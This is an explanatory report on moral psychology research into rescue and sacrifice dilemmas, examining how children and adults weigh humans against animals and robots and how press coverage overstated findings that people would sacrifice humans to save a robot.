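# Saving a robot, an animal or a human: how children and adults choose in rescue dilemmas

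## What does a rescue dilemma measure?

In a rescue dilemma, two parties are in danger and the participant can save only one. Moral psychologists use these dilemmas to measure how much children and adults think animals and machines matter compared with humans. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks et al., 2021) gave both age groups a version in which two boats are sinking and nobody on either boat can swim. One boat holds a person and the other holds a dog or a pig, or sometimes a hundred of them. Researchers can also put a robot in the second boat. The robot is then a possible victim, unlike in research on self-driving cars, where the machine makes the choice.

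If a participant saves a person rather than a dog, the researcher learns that this participant ranks the person above the dog in this story, but not by how much or why. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) infer from such a choice that the participant sees the rescued party as morally more important. They allow that this importance might be greater weight when adding up costs and benefits, a right that takes precedence over the other party's claims, or a stronger duty to give aid. A single choice can't distinguish among these three possibilities. It may also reflect what the participant would like to do rather than what they think is right, so Wilks et al. ran a second study that asked which boat "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would save.

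### Standing, priority and perceived minds

A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so harming it wrongs it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas smashing a parked car wrongs the car's owner. A being has moral priority over another if people save or protect it first when their interests conflict. Two beings can both have standing but differ in priority. A father who saves his own daughter from drowning before a stranger's child need not think that the other child counts for less, and Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, distinguish such special obligations from moral status. Being rescued first also doesn't guarantee other kinds of regard. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, give the example of the Titanic, where women and children went into the lifeboats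 first at a time when women in the United States did not have the right to vote.

A person's moral circle is the set of beings they regard as deserving moral concern. Psychologists often draw it as rings, with the most valued beings at the centre.

Speciesism is harder to define, because some researchers use the word more strictly than others. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, define it as assigning different moral worth on the basis of species membership. On the strict reading, a speciesist gives a being more or less weight because of its species alone, with other traits held equal. Saving a person over a dog doesn't by itself show speciesism in this sense, since the person is also cleverer, probably has longer to live, and has relatives who will grieve. To test for it, researchers have to equalise such traits. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in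 *Becoming Speciesist*, did this for intelligence and the capacity to feel with a story about a magical snowfall that left some monkeys exactly as clever as some people. *Humans first* uses the term "moral anthropocentrism" for the view that humans come first, whatever the reason.

Choices about robots depend a good deal on what participants believe a robot is. Mind perception means attributing mental capacities to a being, whether or not it has them. Psychologists commonly divide these capacities into agency (the capacity to plan, remember, communicate and control oneself) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear, hunger or joy). Wilks et al. asked how smart a dog is, which roughly concerns agency, and how much it can feel pain or feel sad and scared, which concerns experience. Someone could attribute a lot of agency to a robot but no experience. Anthropomorphism means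 attributing human traits, especially thoughts and feelings, to something that is not human.

### Concern, wrongness and priority

The simplest way to measure moral concern is to ask about one being at a time. In 2018, Neldner and colleagues had children aged 4 to 10 sort pictures of people, animals and plants into nested circles by how much they cared about them. A child can put every picture in the innermost circle without giving anything up, which Wilks et al. give as one reason for preferring choices to ratings.

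A rating of care may also reflect affection. *How children and adults value different animal lives* warns against equating a liking for animals with moral concern for them. The two may differ even within one person. Caviola and Capraro (2020) found that participants prioritized humans over animals less strongly when told to think emotionally than when told to deliberate. The researchers suggest that people like animals in general but, on reflection, attribute higher moral status to humans.

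Researchers can instead ask how wrong it would be to harm a being, but the answer depends on the harm. In a 2019 study by Sommer and colleagues, which Wilks et al. cite, children thought it equally wrong to physically hurt a dog or a child, but more wrong to give away a child than a dog. So a single rating can't capture how wrong people think it is to harm a dog.

Measuring priority takes a third sort of question, in which two beings compete. Consider a woman who says that she cares "a lot" about dogs and about children, and that hitting either is "very wrong", but who saves the child from a sinking boat. Her choice does not contradict her ratings, which are at the top of the scale and so cannot show a difference between dog and child. The questions also concern different losses. A blow may hurt a dog as much as a child, but most people think the child loses more by drowning. When only one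 can be saved, she would make the same choice whether she valued the child slightly more or far more, or believed that humans owe each other rescue first. A person could also, as Wilks et al. imagine, dislike people and love animals but still feel uncomfortable saving an animal over a human.

A participant who calls it wrong to hit a robot has said very little about whom to save. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom collected judgements about a human boy and a humanoid robot in three experiments and donation choices in a fourth.

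### From choices to weights

Researchers can estimate how much more a participant values a human than an animal by varying the numbers in the dilemma. Suppose a participant saves one human over 10 dogs, but saves 100 dogs over one human. If weights add up, so that ten dogs count ten times as much as one, this participant gives a human between 10 and 100 times the weight of a dog. A further question about 30 dogs would narrow the range to between 10 and 30 if the participant saves the dogs, or between 30 and 100 if they save the human. Wilks et al. used 1, 2, 10 and 100 animals, which keeps the task short enough for a five-year-old but gives only a coarse estimate.

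A participant who saves the human every time gives the researcher only a lower bound, and it is tempting to read that as a huge number. Several quite different attitudes produce the same row of answers:

- The participant adds, and a human weighs more than 100 dogs. At 1,000 dogs the answer might change.
- The participant counts each further dog for less than the one before. If every dog adds half as much as the previous one, the total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) never reaches 2, and a human with the weight of three dogs outweighs any number of them.
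- The participant rejects adding altogether. One can compare the parties one by one, find that no single dog has as strong a claim as the human, and stop there.
- The other party has no weight at all. This is far-fetched for dogs, which most people think matter at least somewhat, but many people may hold it about robots, and a hundred times nothing is nothing.

When more choices of the same kind don't distinguish these attitudes, a different question sometimes will. Wilks et al. also asked participants to choose between saving one human and saving ten. Someone who saves the ten, but would save one human over any number of dogs, is willing to count humans and has some special reason not to let dogs add up to a human. To test for the last attitude on the list, researchers can return to ratings and ask whether it is wrong to harm the robot at all.

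A child's choice to save 10 dogs over one person can also be misread, because the child may simply like the bigger number. Wilks et al. therefore included a choice between one person and 10 plates.

### Rescue and sacrifice

In the boats story, both parties will drown unless somebody helps, and the participant harms neither. In a sacrificial dilemma, by contrast, the participant must decide whether to harm or endanger one party to save others. The best-known example is the footbridge case, where the only way to stop a runaway train from killing five people is to push one person off a bridge into its path. Most people will not push, but it would be odd to conclude from this that they value the one person above the five.

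In an experiment by Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 905 Americans read about a sudden virus that would kill 100 individuals unless someone deliberately infected 10 healthy ones to find a vaccine. For each participant, the 10 and the 100 all belonged to the same species. Of those who read about humans, 65 per cent said that it was never right to harm the 10, however many it would save, compared with 25 per cent of those who read about pigs. The 65 per cent objected to the act of harming the 10, since they could not have ranked the 10 above the 100 by species when all of them were human.

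Comparing humans with pigs does give some information about value. The act is the same in both stories, so the drop from 65 to 25 per cent has to come from how participants regard the victims. The paper concludes that people's constraints on harming a being weaken as they value it less. But any single refusal rate reflects both how much people value the victim and how strongly they object to the act. It also depends on how the harm is done, since people are more willing to sacrifice someone by throwing a switch than by pushing, even with the same number of lives at stake.

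This matters for robots because a much-cited experiment by Nijssen and colleagues used sacrifice dilemmas. *What is the value of a robot life?* (Radboud University, 2019) reports that participants were less likely to sacrifice a robot for a group of people when the story described the robot as having thoughts, pain and emotions. Comparing one robot with another is sound because the act stays the same, but a participant's refusal to sacrifice a robot doesn't show that they would pull it out of the water before a person.

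Both designs usually rely on imagined cases. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues describe an exception, a 2018 study by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which participants could press a button to redirect an electric shock from five caged mice to a single one. Faced with the cages, 84 per cent pressed it, while 66 per cent of people who only read about the situation said they would. This 18-point gap is a reason to treat the percentages from any hypothetical dilemma as approximate.

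### When people decline to choose

Many dilemma studies offer only two answers, which can distort the results. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) responded to the Moral Machine experiment, a very large online study in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill. When Bigman and Gray forced participants to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When other participants were also given the option to treat both groups equally, 97.9 per cent took it. The forced choice had made what may be only a tie-breaker look like a strong preference. A forced choice between a person and a dog could exaggerate a preference in the same way.

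The boats task also has a third answer, "can't decide", but it differs from Bigman and Gray's. Wilks et al. told children to use it if the choice was too hard. A child might find it hard because the person and the dog seem to matter equally, because the two seem impossible to compare, or because deciding who drowns is upsetting. Varying the numbers helps separate these reasons. A child who gives a person and a dog the same weight should save two dogs over one person, so a child who still can't decide between one person and ten dogs is probably not weighing them as equals. Even an explicit option of equal treatment can be ambiguous. Paulo and Bigman argue that people can understand "equal" in different ways, and they prefer to speak of impartiality.

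Caviola, Wilks and colleagues scored a choice for one party as −1, a choice for the other as 1 and "cannot decide" as 0. They treated these scores as an interval scale, on the ground that the answers form a continuum. This is a reasonable shortcut for comparing group averages, but an average near zero does not necessarily mean indifference. In one dilemma, 58 American children chose between a very smart person and a less smart one. The mean was 0.00, the same as if every child had said "cannot decide". But the standard deviation, which measures how far answers spread around the mean, was 0.90. With 58 children and a mean of exactly zero, only one split fits that figure, with 23 children saving the smarter person, 23 saving the less smart one and 12 unable to decide. Nearly four in five therefore took a side. Neither the mean nor the split shows whether they had opposite convictions or chose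 more or less at random. Finding out would require asking the same children repeatedly.

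## How strongly do adults put humans before animals, and why?

Psychologists recorded the preference for humans well before they tried to explain it. In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students variants of a runaway trolley dilemma and a lifeboat dilemma, in which someone must go overboard, to find out which features of the victims influenced their choices. Species was among the strongest influences, along with whether a victim was a Nazi and whether a victim was the participant's relative or friend. The number of lives at stake mattered less, and whether the animal belonged to an endangered species had only a weak effect.

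A ranking of influences doesn't show how many people saved the human. The choices also shift fairly easily. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) described the same dilemmas to half of their participants in terms of killing and to the other half in terms of saving. The wording strongly influenced the choices, even though the outcomes were identical. So a percentage from a story about a car that must hit somebody isn't directly comparable with one from a story about a medicine that can save somebody.

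### Whose pet, and which person?

In *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013) asked 573 people to imagine a bus heading towards a pet and a person, with time to save only one. Each participant answered twelve versions, in which the person was a foreign tourist, a stranger from the participant's home town, a distant cousin, a best friend, a grandparent or a sibling, and the pet was either the participant's own or someone else's. The percentages below are the shares of participants who said they would save the pet.

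| Person in danger | Own pet: women | Own pet: men | Someone else's pet: women | Someone else's pet: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign tourist | 44.9 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Hometown stranger | 41.9 | 27.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Distant cousin | 27.3 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Best friend | 11.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| Grandparent | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Sibling | 4.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Overall, 40.2 per cent saved their own pet over the tourist, but only 12.6 per cent saved someone else's pet. The lower figure is consistent with the boats study by Wilks et al., in which 85 per cent of adults saved one person over one unfamiliar dog, as Emma Young reports for the British Psychological Society. Women chose their own pet significantly more often than men did when the person was the tourist, the stranger or the cousin. When the person was closer, or the pet was someone else's, the differences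 between the sexes did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

The 40 per cent figure is probably too high for the general public. Topolski and colleagues recruited partly through a social website for pet owners, about three quarters of the participants had a pet at the time, and two thirds were women. The people in danger always appeared in the same order, from tourist to sibling, so participants could anticipate the pattern and may have adjusted their answers to look consistent.

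Of the participants who gave a written explanation for saving the tourist over their own pet, 91.9 per cent said that human life is more valuable. Among the explanations for saving the pet, 59.7 per cent mentioned love or a family bond, and about 27 per cent shifted the responsibility to someone else, for instance by saying that the tourist should have been smart enough to get out of the way. Only 1.9 per cent said that an animal's life is as important as a human's. So most of those who chose the pet seem to have favoured an animal that was theirs, much as the father in the drowning example favours his daughter, without thinking that animals in general matter as much as people. Topolski and colleagues also asked "Who would you save?", not who ought to be saved.

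Topolski and colleagues think people use two mental systems, a fast emotional one that favours the pet and a slower rational one that overrides it. Written reasons are weak evidence for this, since someone can decide in an instant and only afterwards come up with a reason such as "human life is more valuable". *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) gives better support, because it reports an experiment in which the researchers told participants to rely on emotion or to deliberate.

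### Forty million decisions about a car

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used dilemmas that did not involve participants' own pets or relatives. Its website showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. If the car stayed on course, one group would die, and if it swerved, another would. In each session, visitors chose the outcome they preferred for 13 accidents. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

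The site varied nine factors across the accidents, among them the victims' age, sex and number, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the victims were humans or pets. Because these factors changed in many combinations, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over all the others. For species, the effect is a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(visitors spare the victims, if human) − P(visitors spare the victims, if pets)

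A value of 0 would mean that species made no difference, and a value of 1 that visitors always spared the humans. The three largest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues give the effect for age as 0.49, but show the effect for species as a bar in a chart. It must be larger than 0.49, since Wilks et al. describe species and number as the two strongest preferences. If visitors have to spare exactly one side, the two probabilities add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means sparing the favoured side about 75 per cent of the time. So visitors spared the humans in more than three quarters of the decisions between humans and pets.

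That is a large majority, though the setting allowed no ties. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by their pattern of answers. One group, made up mainly of Latin American countries together with France and some territories with French ties, preferred humans over pets much less strongly than the other two did. Across the whole sample, visitors' self-reported traits, such as sex, income and religiosity, made little difference, and no subgroup preferred the pets. Being human doesn't always seem to put a character ahead of an animal, since in a chart that ranks single characters by how readily visitors spared them, the criminal comes below the dog and above only the cat.

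The visitors chose to take part, so their 40 million decisions measure the preferences of people who visit such a site very precisely, but those of everybody else less well. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection. They point out that differences between countries' answers follow known cultural differences, which is some evidence that the answers weren't arbitrary but doesn't make the sample representative.

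### When the chimpanzee is as clever as the human

All of these participants may have saved the human because they thought that humans have richer minds than dogs or cats, or because being human mattered to them in itself. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola and colleagues found that people valued some species less than others even after the analysis adjusted for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and capacity to feel. That adjustment depends on how accurately the ratings captured those beliefs. In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues instead told participants exactly what mental abilities each individual had.

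In the first experiment, 250 Americans read about scientists who were studying chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans. Individuals with "lower" capacity had only rudimentary communication, no self-awareness and no ability to plan. Those with "higher" capacity had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. Participants also read that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all the individuals could feel pain equally. Two individuals then caught a lethal disease, and there was only enough medicine for one. Participants rated whom they should save "from an ethical perspective" on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant that both choices were equally right.

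A second experiment, with 253 people, included chimpanzees with greater mental capacities than real ones have. The humans and chimpanzees in the dilemmas had capacities at the level of an animal, at the level of a typical human, or above the human level. The researchers averaged each participant's answers separately over three dilemmas in which the human had the greater capacities, three in which the two were equal, and three in which the chimpanzee had the greater capacities. The table gives percentages of participants.

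| Experiment | Minds | Save the human | Equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human higher, chimpanzee lower | 85.6 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| First | Both higher | 78.0 | 18.8 | 3.2 |
| First | Both lower | 77.2 | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| First | Human lower, chimpanzee higher | 66.0 | 20.4 | 13.6 |
| Second | Human above chimpanzee | 85.0 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| Second | Equal | 70.0 | 26.9 | 3.1 |
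| Second | Chimpanzee above human | 53.3 | 17.8 | 28.9 |

Differences in mind alone don't explain most participants' choices. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal minds, at least 70 per cent saved the human even though they could answer "equally right", so the majority in these studies can't be due to a forced choice. Most participants also didn't put the chimpanzee first when it had the better mind.

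The patients' mental abilities still affected choices considerably. In the second experiment, support for saving the human fell by almost 32 percentage points, to 53.3 per cent, between the comparisons most and least favourable to the human. That final figure is not significantly more than half, although the average answer still favoured the human. Participants also weighed intelligence unevenly. When both patients were chimpanzees, 61.7 per cent saved the cleverer one, compared with only 51.4 per cent when both were human.

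Some participants may have doubted that the chimpanzees were as clever as described, so the researchers had participants rate each individual's capacities. In the first experiment, they left out 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' capacities at least five points out of 100 below those of the matching humans, but the pattern was the same with those people included. It was also the same when the researchers left out participants who thought that the chimpanzees could suffer less. A participant might still have imagined some ability that only the human had, but the instructions left little room for it.

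### What remains once the minds match

A test for speciesism in the strict sense has to hold other traits equal. In these stories, intelligence, moral sense and the capacity for pain are equal, and species still makes a large difference. Caviola and colleagues therefore conclude that speciesism is the main source of the priority for humans. But "other traits" covers more than minds, and the stories leave several of them open:

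- Lifespan. A participant who expects the human to live longer may save the human because more years of life are at stake.
- Social ties. The descriptions give both patients the same ability to form relationships. They don't say who has parents or friends waiting at home.
- Appearance. Even a brilliant chimpanzee looks like a chimpanzee, and people may respond to a human face.
- Kinship. Humans are more closely related to one another than to any chimpanzee, and may feel that they owe their own kind something extra.

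Kinship differs from the rest because favouring one's own kind is a form of speciesism under the definition in *Humans first*. Caviola and colleagues call this form species-relativism, the view that every individual should put its own species first. They contrast it with species-absolutism, the view that everyone, including chimpanzees, should put humans first. A species-relativist can favour humans without thinking they are worth more than other species.

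To separate the two views, the researchers changed the species of the rescuer. In their story, chimpanzees and humans of comparable ability were trapped in a building, and a single rescuer could bring food to one group. When the rescuer was human, 79 per cent of participants said the food should go to the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60 per cent said it should go to the chimpanzees. The humans' longer lives or grieving families can't explain this reversal, because those were the same whoever brought the food. Many participants evidently thought that a rescuer may, or should, favour its own kind.

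The gap between 79 and 60 per cent is harder to interpret. Caviola and colleagues take it as a sign of some absolutism, but the same gap would appear if participants believed that the humans had more years or more relatives to lose. In another, cleaner test, 214 participants read about two extraterrestrial species, Atlans and Bredlans, whose mental capacities were as advanced as those of humans. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, neither of them its own species, 71.8 per cent of participants said that it should flip a coin. The rest leaned slightly towards humans, with 18.2 per cent saying that it should save the human and 10.0 per cent the Bredlan. By comparison, 55.8 per cent thought that a human rescuer should save a human over an Atlan. Much of the priority given to humans in these experiments therefore seems to reflect loyalty to one's own group, at least when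 the other party has a mind like ours.

Some philosophers argue that a severely impaired human has full moral status because humans typically have advanced minds. If ordinary people reasoned this way, they would give more weight to an individual from a typically intelligent species than to an equally able individual from a typically simple one. Caviola and colleagues tested this with 559 people and two versions of the Atlans. Participants put humans first 55.1 per cent of the time when Atlans were typically intelligent and 60.2 per cent of the time when they were typically simple, a difference that was not statistically significant. The argument may still be right as ethics, but it doesn't seem to describe how most people think.

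In that experiment 85.3 per cent of participants put humans before monkeys, a larger share than put humans before either kind of Atlan, although the story gave the monkeys the same individual capacities as the Atlans. A follow-up found a similar gap. Its participants rated typical Atlans and typical monkeys as about equally intelligent and similar to humans, but they saw the monkey as much more of an animal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may hold a specific bias against animals, but they call this evidence exploratory, since an intelligent monkey may be harder to imagine than an intelligent alien. If the bias is real, it might not extend to a robot with a human-like mind, but researchers would have to test that directly.

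### Harming one to save several

Adults also accept harming one animal to save several animals more readily than harming one human to save several humans, as the vaccine story in the previous section showed. The title of Caviola and colleagues' paper, *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, alludes to an idea of the philosopher Robert Nozick. A utilitarian approves of whatever produces the most welfare overall, including harming a few to save more. A Kantian holds that one may not use a person merely as a means, even for a good end. In Nozick's hybrid, utilitarianism applies to animals and Kantianism to people.

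Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, argue that ordinary people don't think this way. In their view, people hold moral constraints against harming both humans and animals, but the constraints protecting animals are much weaker. The answers about pigs in the vaccine story support this view. A quarter of participants said that harming 10 pigs is wrong however many pigs it saves, and someone who only counted lives would have no reason to say that.

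*Humans first* also gives evidence for weak constraints. Of the participants asked whom to help, 81.8 per cent put a human before a monkey. Of those asked whether they would actively harm the monkey if that were the only way to help the human, 57 per cent were willing. If people only compared the value of the two beings, the percentages should have been similar. The comparison isn't perfect, because refusing to harm the monkey meant doing nothing, whereas both answers to the first question involved helping someone. Still, the 25-point gap is what one would expect if participants were somewhat reluctant to harm a monkey even to help a human.

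Adults' stronger protection of humans doesn't depend much on the humans' mental capacities. Caviola and colleagues report from their earlier work that people are less willing to harm humans than animals even when the humans are severely impaired, or in a persistent vegetative state with no mental capacities. This fits the chimpanzee experiments, in which humans with limited mental capacities kept most of their priority.

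People who reason like utilitarians about humans do not necessarily extend the same concern to animals. *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals* describes a study in which Bègue and Laine asked participants on a French website whether they would push the man in the footbridge case and how far they agreed with two statements about animals. Those who would push tended to have more hostile attitudes to animals. Utilitarian philosophers usually argue that equal suffering matters equally in any species, so willingness to push is a poor sign that someone holds the whole theory. It may partly reflect a weaker aversion to causing harm, which would also affect attitudes to animals.

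### People who value nature above humans

*Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 25 per cent of respondents valued nature over humans, while about 35 per cent valued humans over nature. It reanalysed multinational surveys of 7,443 students and nationally representative samples totalling 640,178 people from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. Valuing nature over humans was more common in countries with higher human development and better environmental performance, but such national characteristics explained only 5 to 7 per cent of the variation in the moral worth that people attributed.

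The 25 per cent is much higher than the share of people who chose animals in the rescue studies. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal minds, about 3 per cent of participants in *Humans first* saved the chimpanzee, and in the boats study only 3 per cent of adults saved one pig over one person. This is probably because survey respondents rated the moral worth of nature and of humans without having to let a person die. They could rate both highly and nature slightly higher. Law and colleagues found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans.

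Valuing nature is also different from valuing the individual animal in a sinking boat. Someone who cares deeply about forests and the survival of species may think that one pig's death makes no difference to either. The research that Law and colleagues set out to extend compared nature with human outgroups, such as foreigners, whom many people value less than their own circle. Law and colleagues found that valuing nature over humans was somewhat associated with bias against outgroups, so low regard for certain humans may partly explain the ranking. To learn what these respondents would do in a rescue, researchers would have to ask them to choose between a particular animal and a particular person. The closest evidence comes from Petrinovich and colleagues' dilemmas, where whether an animal was from an endangered species had a weak effect on choices. This suggests that concern for a species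 does little to make people save one of its members when a human life is at stake.

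## Do adults save a feeling robot over human beings?

Unlike the aliens and gifted monkeys in *Humans first*, a robot isn't alive, and people generally doubt that robots feel much. *Saving the robot or the human?* (Nijssen, Müller and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a story about a robot's inner life would make adults less willing to sacrifice it to save injured people. The story did make them less willing, but they still sacrificed robots more readily than they sacrificed humans. Several news outlets overstated this result, reporting that people would sacrifice humans to save a robot.

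### One individual against a group

Soldiers sometimes mourn the robots that clear mines for them, and even give them funerals. Sari Nijssen, a behavioural scientist then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, says in the university's press release *What is the value of a robot life?* that she wanted to find out how far this empathy goes.

She and her colleagues asked participants to imagine a group of injured people whom they could save by sacrificing one individual. That individual was a human, a robot with human features or a robot that was plainly a machine. Participants also read a story about the robot, either a neutral version or one that gave it human attributes, such as compassion or its own perceptions and thoughts.

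*Caring About Robots* (2019), a commentary from the New England Skeptical Society (NESS), reports that participants in this first study were more likely to sacrifice a robot than a human, although some refused to sacrifice the robot. They were less likely to sacrifice a robot that looked human than one that looked like a machine. They were also less likely to do so after the humanising story than after the neutral one. According to Radboud University, participants found the dilemma harder the more human the robot seemed to them. This difficulty doesn't show which way they decided, since someone can find the choice hard and still save the people.

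The humanising story in the first study described a robot with compassion, perceptions and thoughts, which gave it both experience and agency. Either might have made participants want to spare it, so the researchers ran a second study with separate stories, one about a robot that acts on its own initiative and one about a robot with feelings. The story about feelings had the larger effect.

This would make sense if participants thought that harming a being wrongs it only if it can feel. Another possible explanation is that people already believe robots can think, so they learn little from a story about a robot that thinks.

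In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) asked 151 people in London libraries and cafés to read short descriptions of robots and rate their minds on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants who knew nothing about the robots' purpose rated their cognition (self-control, analytical thinking and rationality) at 64.6 and their capacity for emotion at only 11.6. When the description said that the robots would work in a social role, such as keeping lonely people company, the emotion rating rose to 25.9, while the cognition rating barely changed. If the participants in Nijssen's experiment started from similar beliefs, the story about feelings could change those beliefs much more than the story about agency could. A fair comparison would need two stories that shift beliefs by the same amount.

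In a later study with 110 people, Wang and Krumhuber also found that participants were more inclined to protect robots with high social value from harm, and that this was related to how much emotion they attributed to the robots. That agrees with Nijssen's second study. However, a robot that keeps lonely people company is useful to them, so participants might have protected it partly for the lonely people's sake.

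The robot's looks seem to matter less consistently than its feelings. Nijssen calls a robot's physical appearance secondary in *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+ about her doctoral research. Adults in her research were more inclined to save a robot that looked human, but the human look made them distrust the robot when their own life needed saving.

### "Robot saved, people take the hit"

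The press office of LMU Munich, where Nijssen's co-author Markus Paulus is a professor of developmental psychology, announced the findings in *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019). LMU wrote in the summary that "some people" are willing to endanger human lives out of concern for robots. Further down, it wrote that "many" were willing to do so when they had read about the robot's emotions. LMU did not give a number for either claim.

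Other outlets were less careful. Nijssen's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) links to some of the coverage, and the web addresses give the gist of the headlines. The Dutch radio station BNR reported that people were prepared to sacrifice a human life for a robot, and the German magazine *Forschung & Lehre* reported that test subjects saved a machine instead of humans. The Belgian magazine *Eos* wrote, more cautiously, that we sometimes prefer to save a robot over a group of people. Nijssen had presented the research at a conference in 2017 under the drier title "Anthropomorphism affects utilitarian decision-making about non-human agents in moral dilemmas".

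Readers might take three different claims from the headlines. The weakest, which is true, is that some participants spared the robot and left the injured people without help. A stronger claim is that most participants did so when the robot had feelings. The strongest is that people value such a robot more than they value human beings.

The second claim depends on percentages, which neither university's press release gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 participants would sacrifice a robot after a neutral story, 75 would sacrifice it after a story about its feelings, and 40 would sacrifice a human. The story about feelings would then raise the number who refuse to sacrifice the robot from 10 to 25. A journalist could truthfully report that a quarter of participants let people come to harm to spare the robot, even though three quarters would still save the people. If the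 numbers were instead 60, 45 and 20, a majority would spare the robot with feelings. Both sets of numbers fit the statement that participants were less likely to sacrifice a humanised robot but more likely to sacrifice robots than humans, so we can't tell from that statement whether most participants would still sacrifice the humanised robot.

The third claim would not follow even from the second set of numbers. If refusing to sacrifice a robot meant valuing it above the injured group, then refusing to sacrifice a human would mean valuing one human above several, and hardly anyone draws that conclusion about the footbridge case. The right comparison for the robot is therefore the human victim in Nijssen's experiment, who faced the same kind of sacrifice for the same kind of group. Participants protected the human more than the robot.

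Participants who refused to sacrifice the robot did nothing to the strangers, who were already in danger. The Outline, an online magazine, nevertheless described participants as more willing "to kill anonymous strangers" in the robot's place. Leaving injured people without help for the sake of a robot may well be wrong, but it is a different act from killing them, and many people who would withhold help would never kill them.

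A sceptical commenter on Boing Boing's *People are willing to endanger human lives to protect robots* (2019) wrote that he would never sacrifice a human for a robot, but had often put himself in some danger to rescue a valuable possession. His comment suggests that people might save a robot because it is expensive, not out of concern for its welfare. The robot's value could also explain why a story about feelings mattered. The same robot costs the same whatever the story, but one that really had feelings would be an extraordinary invention, and a participant might hesitate to destroy it for that reason.

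The researchers' conclusions were more modest than the headlines. Paulus says in the LMU release that the participants "attributed a certain moral status to the robot", and Nijssen concludes that people give robots moral value under certain conditions. Both claims concern moral standing rather than moral priority, as this report uses those terms. The soldiers who hold funerals for their robots evidently care about them, but they still send the robots into minefields so that no human has to go.

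Both researchers also gave a practical warning. Paulus suggests that attempts to humanise robots should not go too far, because they could conflict with the robots' purpose of helping us. The NESS commentary makes the same point with the example of a cute face on a bomb-disposal robot. It also illustrates the second study with a robot "making those cartoon sad eyes", but the researchers changed what participants read about the robot, and a written account of a robot's feelings may not affect people in the same way as a sad face. The warning is reasonable as a precaution, but an experiment about imagined emergencies can't show that a trained bomb-disposal team would hesitate.

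### Reluctance to act

Because Nijssen's dilemma is a sacrificial one, a participant could spare the robot without valuing it very highly. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a participant sacrifices the robot only if

n × h > r + c

where n is the number of injured people, h is the weight the participant gives to each of them, r is the weight of the robot, and c is the participant's reluctance to carry out the sacrifice. In a rescue dilemma, where the participant harms nobody, c drops out.

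A participant might give each of five injured people a weight of 1 and the robot a weight of 0.5, and have a reluctance of 5 to sacrifice a being with feelings. The five people add up to 5, while the robot's weight plus the reluctance comes to 5.5, so this participant refuses to sacrifice the robot. But if the robot and one person were both drowning, the same participant would save the person, because 1 is more than 0.5. Someone who values a human twice as much as the robot can therefore give the answer that headlines described as preferring the robot.

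If reluctance to act, c, were the same for every victim, it would make people refuse more often overall, but it wouldn't explain why they refused more often after the humanising story. The story must have changed r or c. It could easily have changed c, since destroying a machine hardly feels harmful until one thinks of the machine as feeling pain. Participants would then have seen the sacrifice as worse, without necessarily ranking the robot any closer to a human.

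Some participants in *Humans first* seemed similarly reluctant to harm a monkey, even to help a human. In a robot version of the sinking boats, this reluctance would not affect the choice.

### Sympathy raised by the story

Participants in Nijssen's experiment learned something about the robot, but the injured people were anonymous, according to the press releases. A story can make its subject vivid, and readers may then want to protect that subject for reasons that have little to do with whether it is a robot or a human.

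An earlier brain-imaging experiment used a similar method with human victims only. In *The Human Factor*, Majdandžić, Bauer and colleagues (2012) had 40 men in a scanner read short texts about fictitious young men, each with a photograph of a face. Half of the texts repeatedly mentioned the man's thoughts and feelings, and were followed by questions that required participants to see things from his point of view. The other texts were purely factual, and were followed by questions about things such as mechanical devices.

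The participants then worked through 24 dilemmas. In each one, a group of people would die or be seriously injured unless the participant sacrificed one of the men described earlier. Participants answered yes or no to a question of the form "will you do it?" Majdandžić and colleagues had tested the dilemmas on other people beforehand and adjusted those that drew too many of one answer, aiming for an even split between yes and no. They also varied which face went with which text and which man appeared in which dilemma, so that a likeable face or an especially gruesome story could not account for the result.

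Participants sacrificed the men less often after reading about their thoughts and feelings. The researchers interpret the brain activity during these decisions as reflecting stronger negative emotion, more emotional conflict and more empathy for the victim. This interpretation is uncertain because the same brain regions are active in many other tasks. The difference in choices doesn't depend on it, but all the participants were men.

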